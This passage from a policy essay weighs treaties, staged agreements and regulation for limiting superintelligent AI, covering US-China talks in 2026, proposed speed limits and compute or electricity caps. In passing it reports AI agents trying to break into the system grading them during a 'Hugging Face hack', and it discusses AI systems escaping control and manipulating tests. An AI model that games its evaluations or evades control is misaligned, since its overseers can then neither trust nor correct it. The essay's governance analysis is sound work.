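A more cynical reading is that governments ban weapons they have little use for. At one conference, a British colonel joked that Norway supported a ban on a weapon "because they don't have any". The blog post quotes a Politico article arguing that armies gave up poison gas because it worked badly. Gas killed about 91,000 soldiers in the First World War, less than a tenth of the total, because masks protected troops and the wind sometimes blew the gas back over the side that released it.

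The recent history of landmines supports this view. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had all joined the treaty that bans them. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, all five gave notice that they would leave because they now had a use for landmines, even though the weapons were as cruel as before.

Other evidence fits less well with the idea that states gave up these weapons because they had little military use. The United States and the Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons until the end of the Cold War, which suggests their generals thought gas was useful. The Soviet Union also hid a huge biological weapons programme for nearly two decades, so it must have seen value in them. And several armies were paying to develop blinding lasers before these were banned.

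Hindsight may also make the explanation look stronger than it is. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that when a state gives up a promising technology because of risk, cost or moral concern, people later assume the technology could never have worked. A fair test would use evidence of what generals wanted before the ban, not what they said about the weapon afterwards.

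Gas had low military value partly because its users could not control it. If leaders came to believe that they could not control ASI either, they would see it as a poor weapon, however powerful. The cynical reading is therefore compatible with the persuasion explanation. Campaigners would still have to convince generals that ASI is useless to them, though this may be easier than convincing them to give up something useful.

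### Restraint without a treaty

When states have abandoned a technology, they have usually done so without a treaty. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, many of which need further study. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for weapons that would scatter radioactive dust. The list also includes nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet version of the internet.

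Governments stopped some projects because they cost too much or seemed unlikely to work, and others because of rivalry between departments. Maas finds that in a few cases officials worried about the risks, treaty commitments, their country's reputation or public pressure. Leaders who are not convinced that AI could cause extinction might still stop an AI project for one of the other reasons. Similarly, American unions opposed child labour in the 1870s largely because children competed with adults for work, and many people now fear that AI will compete with them too.

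A list of 160 cases cannot show how often restraint happens, because nobody has counted the technologies that states went on to build. Nuclear weapons are an exception, and Maas estimates that states began or considered between 31 and 38 programmes. Ten countries have built a bomb, so roughly 70 per cent of the programmes stopped short of one. The superpowers were responsible for much of this restraint. South Korea and Taiwan, for instance, gave up their programmes under pressure from the United States, whose protection was a substitute for a bomb of their own. No country could offer the United States or China a comparable substitute for ASI.

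Grace's examples are mostly civilian. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. In the mid-1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they agreed on safety rules. Nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified food have advanced more slowly than they could have. Grace concludes that economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people think.

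That seems right for technologies that mainly benefit the public. A country that delays a vaccine harms its own patients, but it does not let a rival gain power over it. Few biologists in the 1970s had investors waiting for a return, either. Grace allows for the same doubt about weapons when she lists nuclear and biological weapons and adds that perhaps they "just aren't useful".

Maas is cautious about AI. States found it easier to abandon a technology when it took a long time to build and earned nothing until it was finished, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. By contrast, several competing companies develop AI, and they sell each new model while working on the next. Public dislike of AI has grown since Maas wrote in 2022, so in that respect AI now looks a little more like the technologies that states abandoned.

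### How far the comparison reaches

Six cases are too few to support a general rule, and all of them are well known because a treaty succeeded or failed in public. Maas thinks this makes people too pessimistic, since they forget the weapons that nobody built. But researchers who search for examples of restraint will find more of them than a random sample would contain.

None of the six technologies combined large profits, military value and private developers as AI does. Private companies made CFCs, but armies did not need them. Nuclear and biological weapons mattered to armies, but governments ran the programmes and could close them without bankrupting any companies. Fertility clinics might have sold cloning, but few people wanted to buy it.

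Strong encryption comes closer to AI in this respect. In the early 1990s the American government classed encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export, because it hid messages from intelligence agencies. Programmers published the methods anyway, software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions. Encryption differs from advanced AI, however, in that it needed no expensive chips and nobody thought it might kill its developers.

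## How agreements can be built up in stages

Governments rarely reach a strict ban in one step. The Montreal Protocol began by halving the use of CFCs, and the effort to end nuclear tests began with those in the atmosphere. Several proposals for limiting advanced AI also start with small agreements meant to make larger ones possible.

### What one stage gives the next

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 took 16 years to come into force, mainly because American officials doubted that seismometers could show whether Soviet explosions stayed below 150 kilotons. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites and learned how to interpret seismic readings from those sites. Both governments also gained staff who had worked on a rival's territory, and a routine for bringing in equipment and taking out results. In 1990 they agreed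 on detailed inspection rules and ratified the treaty.

The United States and China could start with a similar exchange, each letting the other's engineers test power sensors at one of its data centres. The engineers would learn which sensors work outside a laboratory, and they could serve as inspectors if the governments later agreed on a limit.

Small agreements can also change what each government believes about the other. Suppose an American president will hold back only if she is at least 50 per cent sure that China will too, as in the assurance game described earlier, and she starts at 40 per cent. A Chinese government that wants restraint would keep every small promise, but one that intends to race might also keep those that require little sacrifice. The table shows how her confidence grows each time she sees China keep a promise.

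| Chance that a racing government would keep the promise anyway | Her confidence after one kept promise | After three | Promises needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 41% | 44% | 8 |
| 80% | 45% | 57% | 2 |
| 50% | 57% | 84% | 1 |

Agreements that require almost no sacrifice are the easiest to sign, but keeping them provides very little evidence of a government's commitment. Eight such agreements, at one a year, would take until the mid-2030s. A single agreement that a government racing to develop advanced AI would find painful, such as opening its largest data centre to inspectors, could provide as much evidence as all eight.

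Staging also reduces what a cheater can gain at any one time. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that two parties who dare not trust each other with a large bargain can divide it into small ones. A party that cheats on one small bargain could then lose all the later ones. But a ban on ASI is hard to divide this way, because most of the gain from cheating comes at the end. A state could keep every early promise and break the last one, so the early stages have to produce inspections good enough to catch cheating in the final stage.

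### A full ban as the last stage

Scher and colleagues call their agreement an "end goal for AI governance" and do not expect governments to adopt it soon. They therefore also lay out a staged route that "slowly builds from the current world" to the full agreement.

Some parts of the agreement depend on others, which limits the order of these stages. Governments have to find the existing chips before inspectors can monitor them, and intelligence agencies and police would do much of the searching. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, while engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that can detect whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. Once the devices worked, governments could allow more uses of the chips with fewer inspections.

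The technical body would also use its own facilities or monitored data centres to test models that developers had trained within the limits. Governments could see a summary of the results but would not get each other's models. The body would learn how capable a model developers can make with a given amount of computation, and could adjust the thresholds accordingly. It would also look for new prompting methods that make old models more capable. This information would be among the most valuable results of an early stage, because nobody will know where the thresholds should be when the agreement starts.

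The number of surprise inspections could also change with experience. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 20 a year in each country and let the Executive Council change the limit by consensus. Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on a number between three and seven. Two governments that had already carried out some inspections would at least know how much secret information an extra one would expose.

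The drawback is that the early stages take time. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes monitoring harder, as chips spread and more companies learn to make them. If the early stages took three years and training became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then allow models that need 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. To forbid the same models as a 10²⁴ FLOP cap adopted now, governments would have to set the later cap at about 4 × 10²² FLOP and find much smaller clusters to enforce it. Finding and registering chips should therefore come early, even if negotiators cannot yet agree on a cap.

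### Amodei's ranking

According to Huamani and Chan, in September 2026 Dario Amodei ranked four possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries by how hard they would be to reach. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests for cyber and biological risks before a model's release, perhaps through a global standards body. Harder still would be a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. The hardest would substantially slow or even pause all AI development.

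Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country able to deter the other. He thought a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The comparison is imperfect because a speed limit only delays the dangerous systems, whereas a missile cap limits arsenals for as long as countries comply with it.

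The easier agreements on this list would not do much to prepare for the harder ones. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons for half a century without training any inspectors, and a ban on using AI to make them could also operate without inspectors. Tests before release would create testers and shared methods, but companies use new models for their own research before releasing them, and a speed limit would have to cover that use. Amodei's separate proposal to place evaluators inside each company would prepare for a speed limit better than the easier agreements would. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and cites the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks.

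That proposal is the first step in a wider plan. Companies would first admit evaluators, companies in democracies would then agree on standards and limits, and governments would finally seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei adds that these steps need not happen strictly in order. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests starting with American regulation and then extending it abroad, whereas the group's earlier plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, put international coordination first. One reason for the change is that American limits would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on those models, the United States would lose less of its lead by going first than the usual picture of a race suggests.

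Amodei does not want to reach the top of his own list. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. It proposes American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace for frontier AI overall. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China. Scher and colleagues see early agreements as steps towards a halt, whereas Amodei hopes they will make a halt unnecessary. Both could support the same first steps, but they would disagree about what should follow the speed limit.

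### A speed limit of 14 days

Anthropic has tried out a small speed limit on itself, a 14-day wait between training each new frontier model and using it to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has not adopted this, but he said it might lengthen its current wait. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. In the meantime, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

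Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14 days are hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, an assumption he calls optimistic.

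Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of d days delays progress by d(1 − 1/s) days. The table shows the total delay over Häggström's six generations.

| Speed of research with each new model, compared with the last | 14-day waits | 60-day waits | 90-day waits |
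|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 2 times | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| 10 times | 76 days | 324 days | 486 days |

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's waits would provide eleven weeks at most. Of the combinations in the table, only 90-day waits with tenfold gains would provide a year. Part of each wait may also cause no extra delay, because companies need time to test a new model anyway.

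Still, a waiting period hardly slows a company whose new models are little better than the old ones, and it slows a company most when its models are improving themselves fastest. Governments could therefore agree on it as a first stage while they still disagree about whether runaway improvement will happen. Checking compliance would be harder, because each government would have to know when the other's companies finish training a model and what they then use it for. Inspectors would need the access that Anthropic has promised its evaluators.

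### Agreeing in advance when to brake

Under Wagman's proposal, the United States and China would agree on warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow down or stop when one appeared, rather than negotiate a speed. The signs could include rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities. They could also include unusual jumps in the use of computing power and methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing. Development would slow down or stop before a model reached the dangerous capability, since by then it might be too late.

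This design handles disagreement about the danger better than the others do. A leader who fears that AI will soon automate its own development can sign expecting the restrictions to take effect, and one who thinks that will never happen can sign expecting that they won't. Neither has to persuade the other first, as long as both accept the measurements.

An agreement triggered by warning signs depends on how precisely they are defined. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, as The Straits Times reported. That speedup would have passed a threshold of one and a half times the normal speed but not a threshold of double. During the Hugging Face hack that summer, AI agents tried to break into the system that was grading them, which looks like an attempt to manipulate a test. Two governments with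 only a general description of the signs could argue for months about whether either event counted.

Companies would also be taking the measurements that could force them to stop. A company close to the limit might record some of its AI systems' work as done by their human supervisors. Wagman accepts that verification cannot be perfect, and wants the chance of being caught to be high enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that complying makes sense.

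The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering whose risk group Wagman used to chair, grew in stages. The G7 countries founded it in 1989. A year later it issued 40 non-binding recommendations, and its members began to assess each other's compliance. In 2000 it started to publish a list of uncooperative countries and territories, which made foreign banks wary of dealing with them. It listed 23 in all, and each had done enough to come off the list by 2006. The pressure worked because rich countries controlled the banks that everyone else needed. Similar pressure could help bring smaller states into an AI agreement, but the United States and China don't have that kind of power over each other.

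### Capping electricity

A cruder proposal would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post by a signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence, argues that AI can improve itself quickly only if companies add enormous computing capacity, so even a coarse cap would delay that improvement significantly. According to Huamani and Chan, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute also suggests restricting data centres' use of electricity and water, though she thinks a coordinated slowdown is "highly unrealistic" at present.

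Such a cap is attractive because governments could do most of the checking through satellites and electricity companies. A gigawatt runs about 640,000 H100-equivalents. If each country may add ten gigawatts and one of them hides ten sites of 10,000 chips each, those sites would use about 0.16 gigawatts, putting the country only 1.6 per cent over its allowance. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, by contrast, one of those sites could break the rules in three days. Governments could therefore adopt an electricity cap with their existing inspection methods and develop better ones in the years that follow.

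But such a cap would not limit what anyone builds with the electricity. If each year chips did 40 per cent more computation per watt and training methods became three times as efficient, the same data centres could achieve about 74 times as much after three years, as long as their owners kept replacing the chips. A meter outside the building also would not provide the audits of frontier development that Martin and Kelly want. China might also object that a cap on new construction preserves America's lead, unless China were allowed to build more.

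### What the United States and China did in 2026

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were badly matched because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

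In May 2026, after President Trump visited China, its foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two countries' trade negotiators were reportedly now coordinating AI issues. These negotiators meet often and have a stable relationship, which makes the talks more likely to continue. According to the analysis, the talks were likely to turn towards trade questions such as export controls. A dispute over tariffs could also set them back.

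The AI dialogue and the incident channel came out of Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round of talks would take place in November. Amodei cites a White House fact sheet on the visit for what he calls an "incident reporting hotline". The Chinese announcement does not define an incident or oblige either government to report one.

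The leaders discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two versions of their understanding in one interview, according to AsiaOne. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version is narrower and would leave armies free to let drones choose individual targets in a battle that a general had ordered. Bessent also mentioned other safeguards.

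The table compares these steps with the designs.

| Step in 2026 | Closest part of a design | What it could contribute | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in May to hold talks | Preparation for any of them | A date and a list of officials | Nothing |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Talks to define Wagman's warning signs | Shared definitions | Nothing |
| Incident channel | Reports that a warning sign has appeared | Early news of accidents | Nothing |
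| Understanding on military decisions | Amodei's ban on narrow dangerous uses | A promise that later talks could make precise | Some military uses |

None of these steps limits the size of a training run, the number of chips or data centres, the release of a model, or the use of AI to improve AI. No inspector from either country has gained access to anything. The two governments have reached part of the agreement that Amodei ranks as easiest. They have not yet counted any chips, as the route that Scher and colleagues propose would require.

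The Shenzhen understanding is nevertheless some evidence that agreements can grow. It extends the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons to other military decisions, and a different American president agreed to it. But the extension took two years, and both promises were easy to make, since few generals want a machine to start a war without their approval.

Other American policy that week was less cooperative. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the meeting. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official might reasonably conclude that the United States wants safeguards on military uses of AI but wants to win in every other area. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A modest next step would be to define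 "incident" and require each side to report one within a set number of days, because each could see whether the other complied.

### How staging fails

Talks can become a substitute for the limits they are meant to produce. In 1973 NATO and the Soviet bloc began negotiating cuts to their armies in central Europe. They spent much of the next 15 years disputing how many soldiers the Soviet bloc had there, and ended the talks in 1989 without a treaty. Meanwhile, either side could cite the talks as evidence that it was addressing the danger. New talks then produced a treaty in less than two years, after Gorbachev had decided to cut his forces. The diplomats' experience may have helped them work so fast, but it had not produced an agreement before the leaders wanted one.

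A hotline can fail in a crisis if one side refuses to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. A government whose AI system had escaped its control might be just as reluctant to talk, since the call would reveal both the accident and how advanced the system was.

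An agreement built in stages can also fall behind the technology. Six months passed between the May announcement and the Shenzhen meeting. At recent rates, the computing power of the largest data centre grows about 1.8-fold in that time, and the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.7. Together, these would let the largest site do about three times as much. Amodei thought in September that dangerous swarms of AI agents could be six to twelve months away. If they arrive that soon, a sequence with a year between stages will reach its second stage too late. Governments could save time by preparing several stages at once, for example by testing sensors and drafting a speed limit while diplomats are still defining an incident.

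An agreed threshold may have no effect even when everyone can see that someone has crossed it. In 1997 European Union governments agreed on fines for members that persistently ran budget deficits above 3 per cent of national income. France and Germany went over the limit, and in November 2003 the other finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. Enforcement required a vote, and the ministers did not want to punish two of their most powerful colleagues. No government has ever paid a fine for its deficit. If the United States and China both had to confirm that a warning sign had appeared, whichever was about to win the race could deny it.

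The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this problem by making the return of UN sanctions automatic. If one participant complained that Iran had broken its promises, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month despite Russian and Chinese objections.

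An AI agreement could copy the clause, so that a slowdown in both countries would begin when either government reported a warning sign and end only when both agreed. A government losing the race might then falsely report one to stop its rival from finishing. The drafters could discourage this by requiring the government reporting a sign to open its own laboratories to inspectors first.

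## Banning first or regulating step by step

Small agreements may fall behind the technology, so some campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence first and build up inspections afterwards. In September 2026 more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham's government to back a bill for such a ban. The government replied that this was not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The main alternative to banning first is iterative regulation, in which governments start with small rules and tighten or loosen them as they learn.

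### The dilemma of control

*The social control of technology* (David Collingridge, 1980) describes a "dilemma of control" that regulators of any new technology face. While the technology is new, they can change its course cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised governments to make decisions they can later reverse or correct, rather than try to predict better.

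Concerns about irreversible harm can support either side. Human extinction would be permanent, whereas people could still try to lift a bad ban, though that might be very hard. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University warn in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that emergency limits on AI could permanently expand state power over what people build, publish and research. Scher and colleagues concede that their own treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more.

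Early control of ASI would also be harder than the dilemma implies. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, controlling a risk takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. An international ban adopted today would start with little of any of these. Over the next few years governments could train inspectors and pass laws while AI projects become smaller and harder to find, so the best time for a ban depends on which happens faster.

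### The case for banning first

Scher and colleagues distinguish dangers that humanity could probably survive, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, from an irreversible loss of control. Governments can learn from the first kind by trial and error. For the second, Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is reason enough to stop. They point out that governments already impose strict rules on nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

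In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject this use of probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has a comparable record for ASI, and forecasters' guesses differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of losing control to the risk from the asteroid 2024 YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements ruled out an impact that year. Research might likewise show that the risk from ASI is zero.

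The comparison is imperfect because astronomers could watch the asteroid without bringing it closer, whereas researchers learn about the dangers of more capable AI partly by building it.

The choice between an early ban and iterative regulation depends less on the size of the danger than this dispute suggests. Let *d* be the probability that companies, if nobody stops them, build a system that causes an irreversible catastrophe, and *h* the probability that an early ban prevents this. Under iterative regulation, let *w* be the probability that a clear warning comes in time, and *a* the probability that governments then act in time. The remaining risk is *d*(1 − *h*) under the ban and *d*(1 − *wa*) under regulation, so the ban is safer if *h* is greater than *wa*, whatever *d* is.

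For example, if *w* is 80 per cent and *a* is 50 per cent, regulation prevents 40 per cent of catastrophes. A ban with a 60 per cent chance of working would be safer. If *d* is 10 per cent, the ban leaves a risk of 4 per cent and regulation leaves 6 per cent. If *d* is 1 per cent, the ban leaves 0.4 per cent and regulation leaves 0.6 per cent. Which course is safer therefore doesn't depend on the size of the danger, though that does determine how much people should give up for the extra safety.

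Scher and colleagues think *w* is low because nobody knows which model will be the last safe one. They want to stop development before AI can automate AI research, since AI might then go from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares the problem to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the virus has spread, when officials know least about it.

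But starting as early as possible is not always best. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause that must be short enough for the leader to keep its lead. In one example, the pause reduces risk most if it starts after 9.2 months. If developers must also keep the danger below a fixed ceiling throughout and finish by a deadline, the best start is after 13.5 months. This is a good argument against using up a short pause too soon. It applies much less to an international ban with no end date, because its members do not need to save their pause for the most useful moment.

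Another reason to hurry is that companies have more to lose over time. Collingridge listed competition, long lead times and large scale among the factors that make a mature technology inflexible, and all three apply to AI companies. Commercial interests can shift in favour of a ban, as they did with CFCs, but AI companies have no obvious substitute for better models.

### How long a pause could hold

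Checking compliance also gets harder with time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause frontier development when the follower is six months behind the leader. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. This takes longer than six months because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as it catches up.

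However, both countries keep adding chips during the pause. After two years, the same secret project would take only 5.7 months. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so it would need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. The agreement stops being worthwhile once this monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause.

| Change to Gan's example | How long the pause can hold |
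|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matched safety research and verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

These figures depend on assumed payoffs and are not a forecast. The effect of the chip gap is probably more reliable than the dates. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement that is practical for the United States and China now may therefore require too much monitoring once China has more chips.

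The same model shows why signing a treaty early is not enough. Gan examines AI Futures' *Plan A*, which includes a five-year pause, about twice as long as the longest in the table. To last that long, a treaty would probably also have to limit the growth in chips or make monitoring much cheaper. Supporters of iterative regulation want to spend the coming years making monitoring cheaper, before anyone's security depends on it.

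### The case for starting small

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should prepare for many possible harms instead of trying to stop one kind of AI. They call this resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit damage and recover from it. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at distributing fixes, and governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, automated tools have found some software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were free for anyone to use, and defenders often gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems.

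In their view, a ban relies on a single barrier. If someone discovers a much cheaper way to train a model, that barrier fails all at once and leaves society with few other defences. They also object to restricting companies for crimes that other people might commit with their products.

Resilience suits the dangers that Scher and colleagues think humanity could survive, but it's less convincing for the one danger they think humanity could not survive, because somebody must still be in control for recovery to be possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system would have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone let it make important decisions, so its faults would show early. The Hugging Face hack is evidence against their argument, because the AI agents broke in during a test, before anyone had trusted them with an important job.

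Even people who agree that advanced AI is dangerous can draft a ban badly. The Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence. One of the six listed traits is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors' press release said existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Anyone who owned or funded such a model could therefore be breaking the law. According to the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas also doubts that governments should ban AI techniques, because the same technique can have both civilian and military uses and may not match any identifiable harm.

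Lawmakers can correct a bad draft before it takes effect. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A treaty is harder to correct, especially if one member can veto amendments. Scher and colleagues avoid much of this problem by limiting computation instead of listing traits, although a limit can also be set at the wrong level.

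A ban would also deny people the benefits of better AI, which nobody can measure in advance. Ferguson cites nuclear history as a warning. The world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads but only 436 working reactors, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 15.5 per cent in 1996 to 8.6 per cent in 2022. He blames this partly on overreaction to a few accidents. Governments restrained nuclear power more effectively than nuclear weapons. They could not easily separate ASI's benefits from its dangers, since the same system might design new medicines and escape control. Having too few reactors is also a mistake that a country can still correct by building more.

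Koonin makes a different objection, that attempts at complete control burden those who comply and create "the illusion of safety without substance". A ban that fails publicly might also discourage governments from trying again, though this did not happen after the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Other governments kept the convention, and in 1993 they signed a chemical weapons treaty with much stronger inspections. The greater worry with ASI is that the first successful violation might leave governments no chance to try again.

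Finally, inspectors need practice, and they can get it from small agreements. They could also get it during the first months of a ban, but their mistakes would then matter more, because a cheater might use a computing cluster that they missed.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* suggests a middle course, in which developers could exceed a compute threshold if they accepted audits of their models, security and management. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise can satisfy both sides, because some measures reduce one danger and increase another. Limits on open-weight models, for example, might help contain ASI but would also leave more of the economy dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw could affect everyone.

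### Koonin's realist agenda

Koonin thinks governments cannot prevent AI development, so he wants them to influence who does it and how. Under his plan, companies would keep records of their models' abilities, safety tests and accidents, and show them in confidence to a government body that could demand changes. Governments would protect power grids and other vital systems, guard model weights against theft, and learn to detect hostile AI. They would also fund interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. Koonin expects this research to make later oversight easier, so this part of his plan fits iterative regulation especially well.

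He supports treaties only where the harm is severe and the legitimate uses are few. His examples are weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. His model is an agreement to screen orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences.

But he says himself that AI is weakening this model, because it can help people design new sequences that are not on the lists. Narrow agreements like this may need constant revision if AI in general keeps improving.

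Koonin also doubts that governments can supervise AI companies as they supervise banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its models. But a company that moved would still need advanced chips, and the United States and its partners control most of the supply. Governments therefore have more power over the largest developers than he suggests, though not over models already published.

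Koonin's other main recommendation is that the United States stay ahead, because he trusts American companies more than their likely replacements. He calls rules that slow only the West "strategic abdication". But Chinese leaders can reason the same way. A US policy of staying ahead gives them little reason to slow down, and their refusal then seems to prove him right about self-interest.

### Ferguson's case for a quick détente

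Ferguson shares many of Koonin's doubts about governments but wants the superpowers to negotiate at once. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits on nuclear weapons until it had caught up with the United States. Ferguson thinks China should instead negotiate while it is behind, because its weakness leaves it open to an American cyberattack.

The United States has reasons to agree too. It has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024, so Ferguson thinks it cannot afford an arms race with China. A frightened China might also try to take control of Taiwan's trade, perhaps by claiming the right to collect its customs duties. That could put the factories that America's lead in computing power depends on under Beijing's influence.

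He proposes that companies make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and that the two governments agree to stop models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos from spreading. This would be much quicker than building up to a ban over many years. But companies could keep developing stronger models for their own use, so it would not be a ban.

It may also be too late for the limit he chose. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Counted from April 2026, that period began in October 2026 and ends in October 2027. Once someone publishes such a model, the two governments can no longer control who has it.

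Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, sees a wider problem with arms control for AI. A few states keep nuclear weapons in known places under military command, whereas AI spreads through ordinary commerce. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models grew from a small share of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang prefers an early-warning system like those for diseases. That would help with accidents and misuse, but a warning is useful only if governments can still stop the danger. Frontier training remains concentrated in a few large sites, so missiles are a better comparison for ASI than Yang suggests.

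### What each explanation implies

Campaigners should choose their work partly according to why there is no ban.

| | Ban first | Start small |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion is the obstacle | Inform leaders, and keep a full treaty text ready for when they are convinced | Small steps may waste the moment, unless they help to convince people |
| Structure is the obstacle | Even convinced leaders refuse to sign, or sign a ban they cannot check | Develop verification, make partial deals and give states reasons to join |

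The top left cell depends on a moment when governments become willing to act. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that a jump in AI's abilities, a serious incident or a geopolitical change could lead states to support binding rules. Such moments may be short. If diplomats then have only a draft on incident reporting, they will probably sign that and stop negotiating.

To see the effect of a wrong diagnosis, suppose the chance of a workable ban equals the chance that leaders become convinced multiplied by the chance that, once convinced, they could make an agreement work. These chances are 10 and 80 per cent in the first column below, and 80 and 10 per cent in the second.

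| | Persuasion is the obstacle | Structure is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a workable ban now | 8% | 8% |
| After persuasion adds 10 points to the first chance | 16% | 9% |
| After better verification and incentives add 10 points to the second | 9% | 16% |

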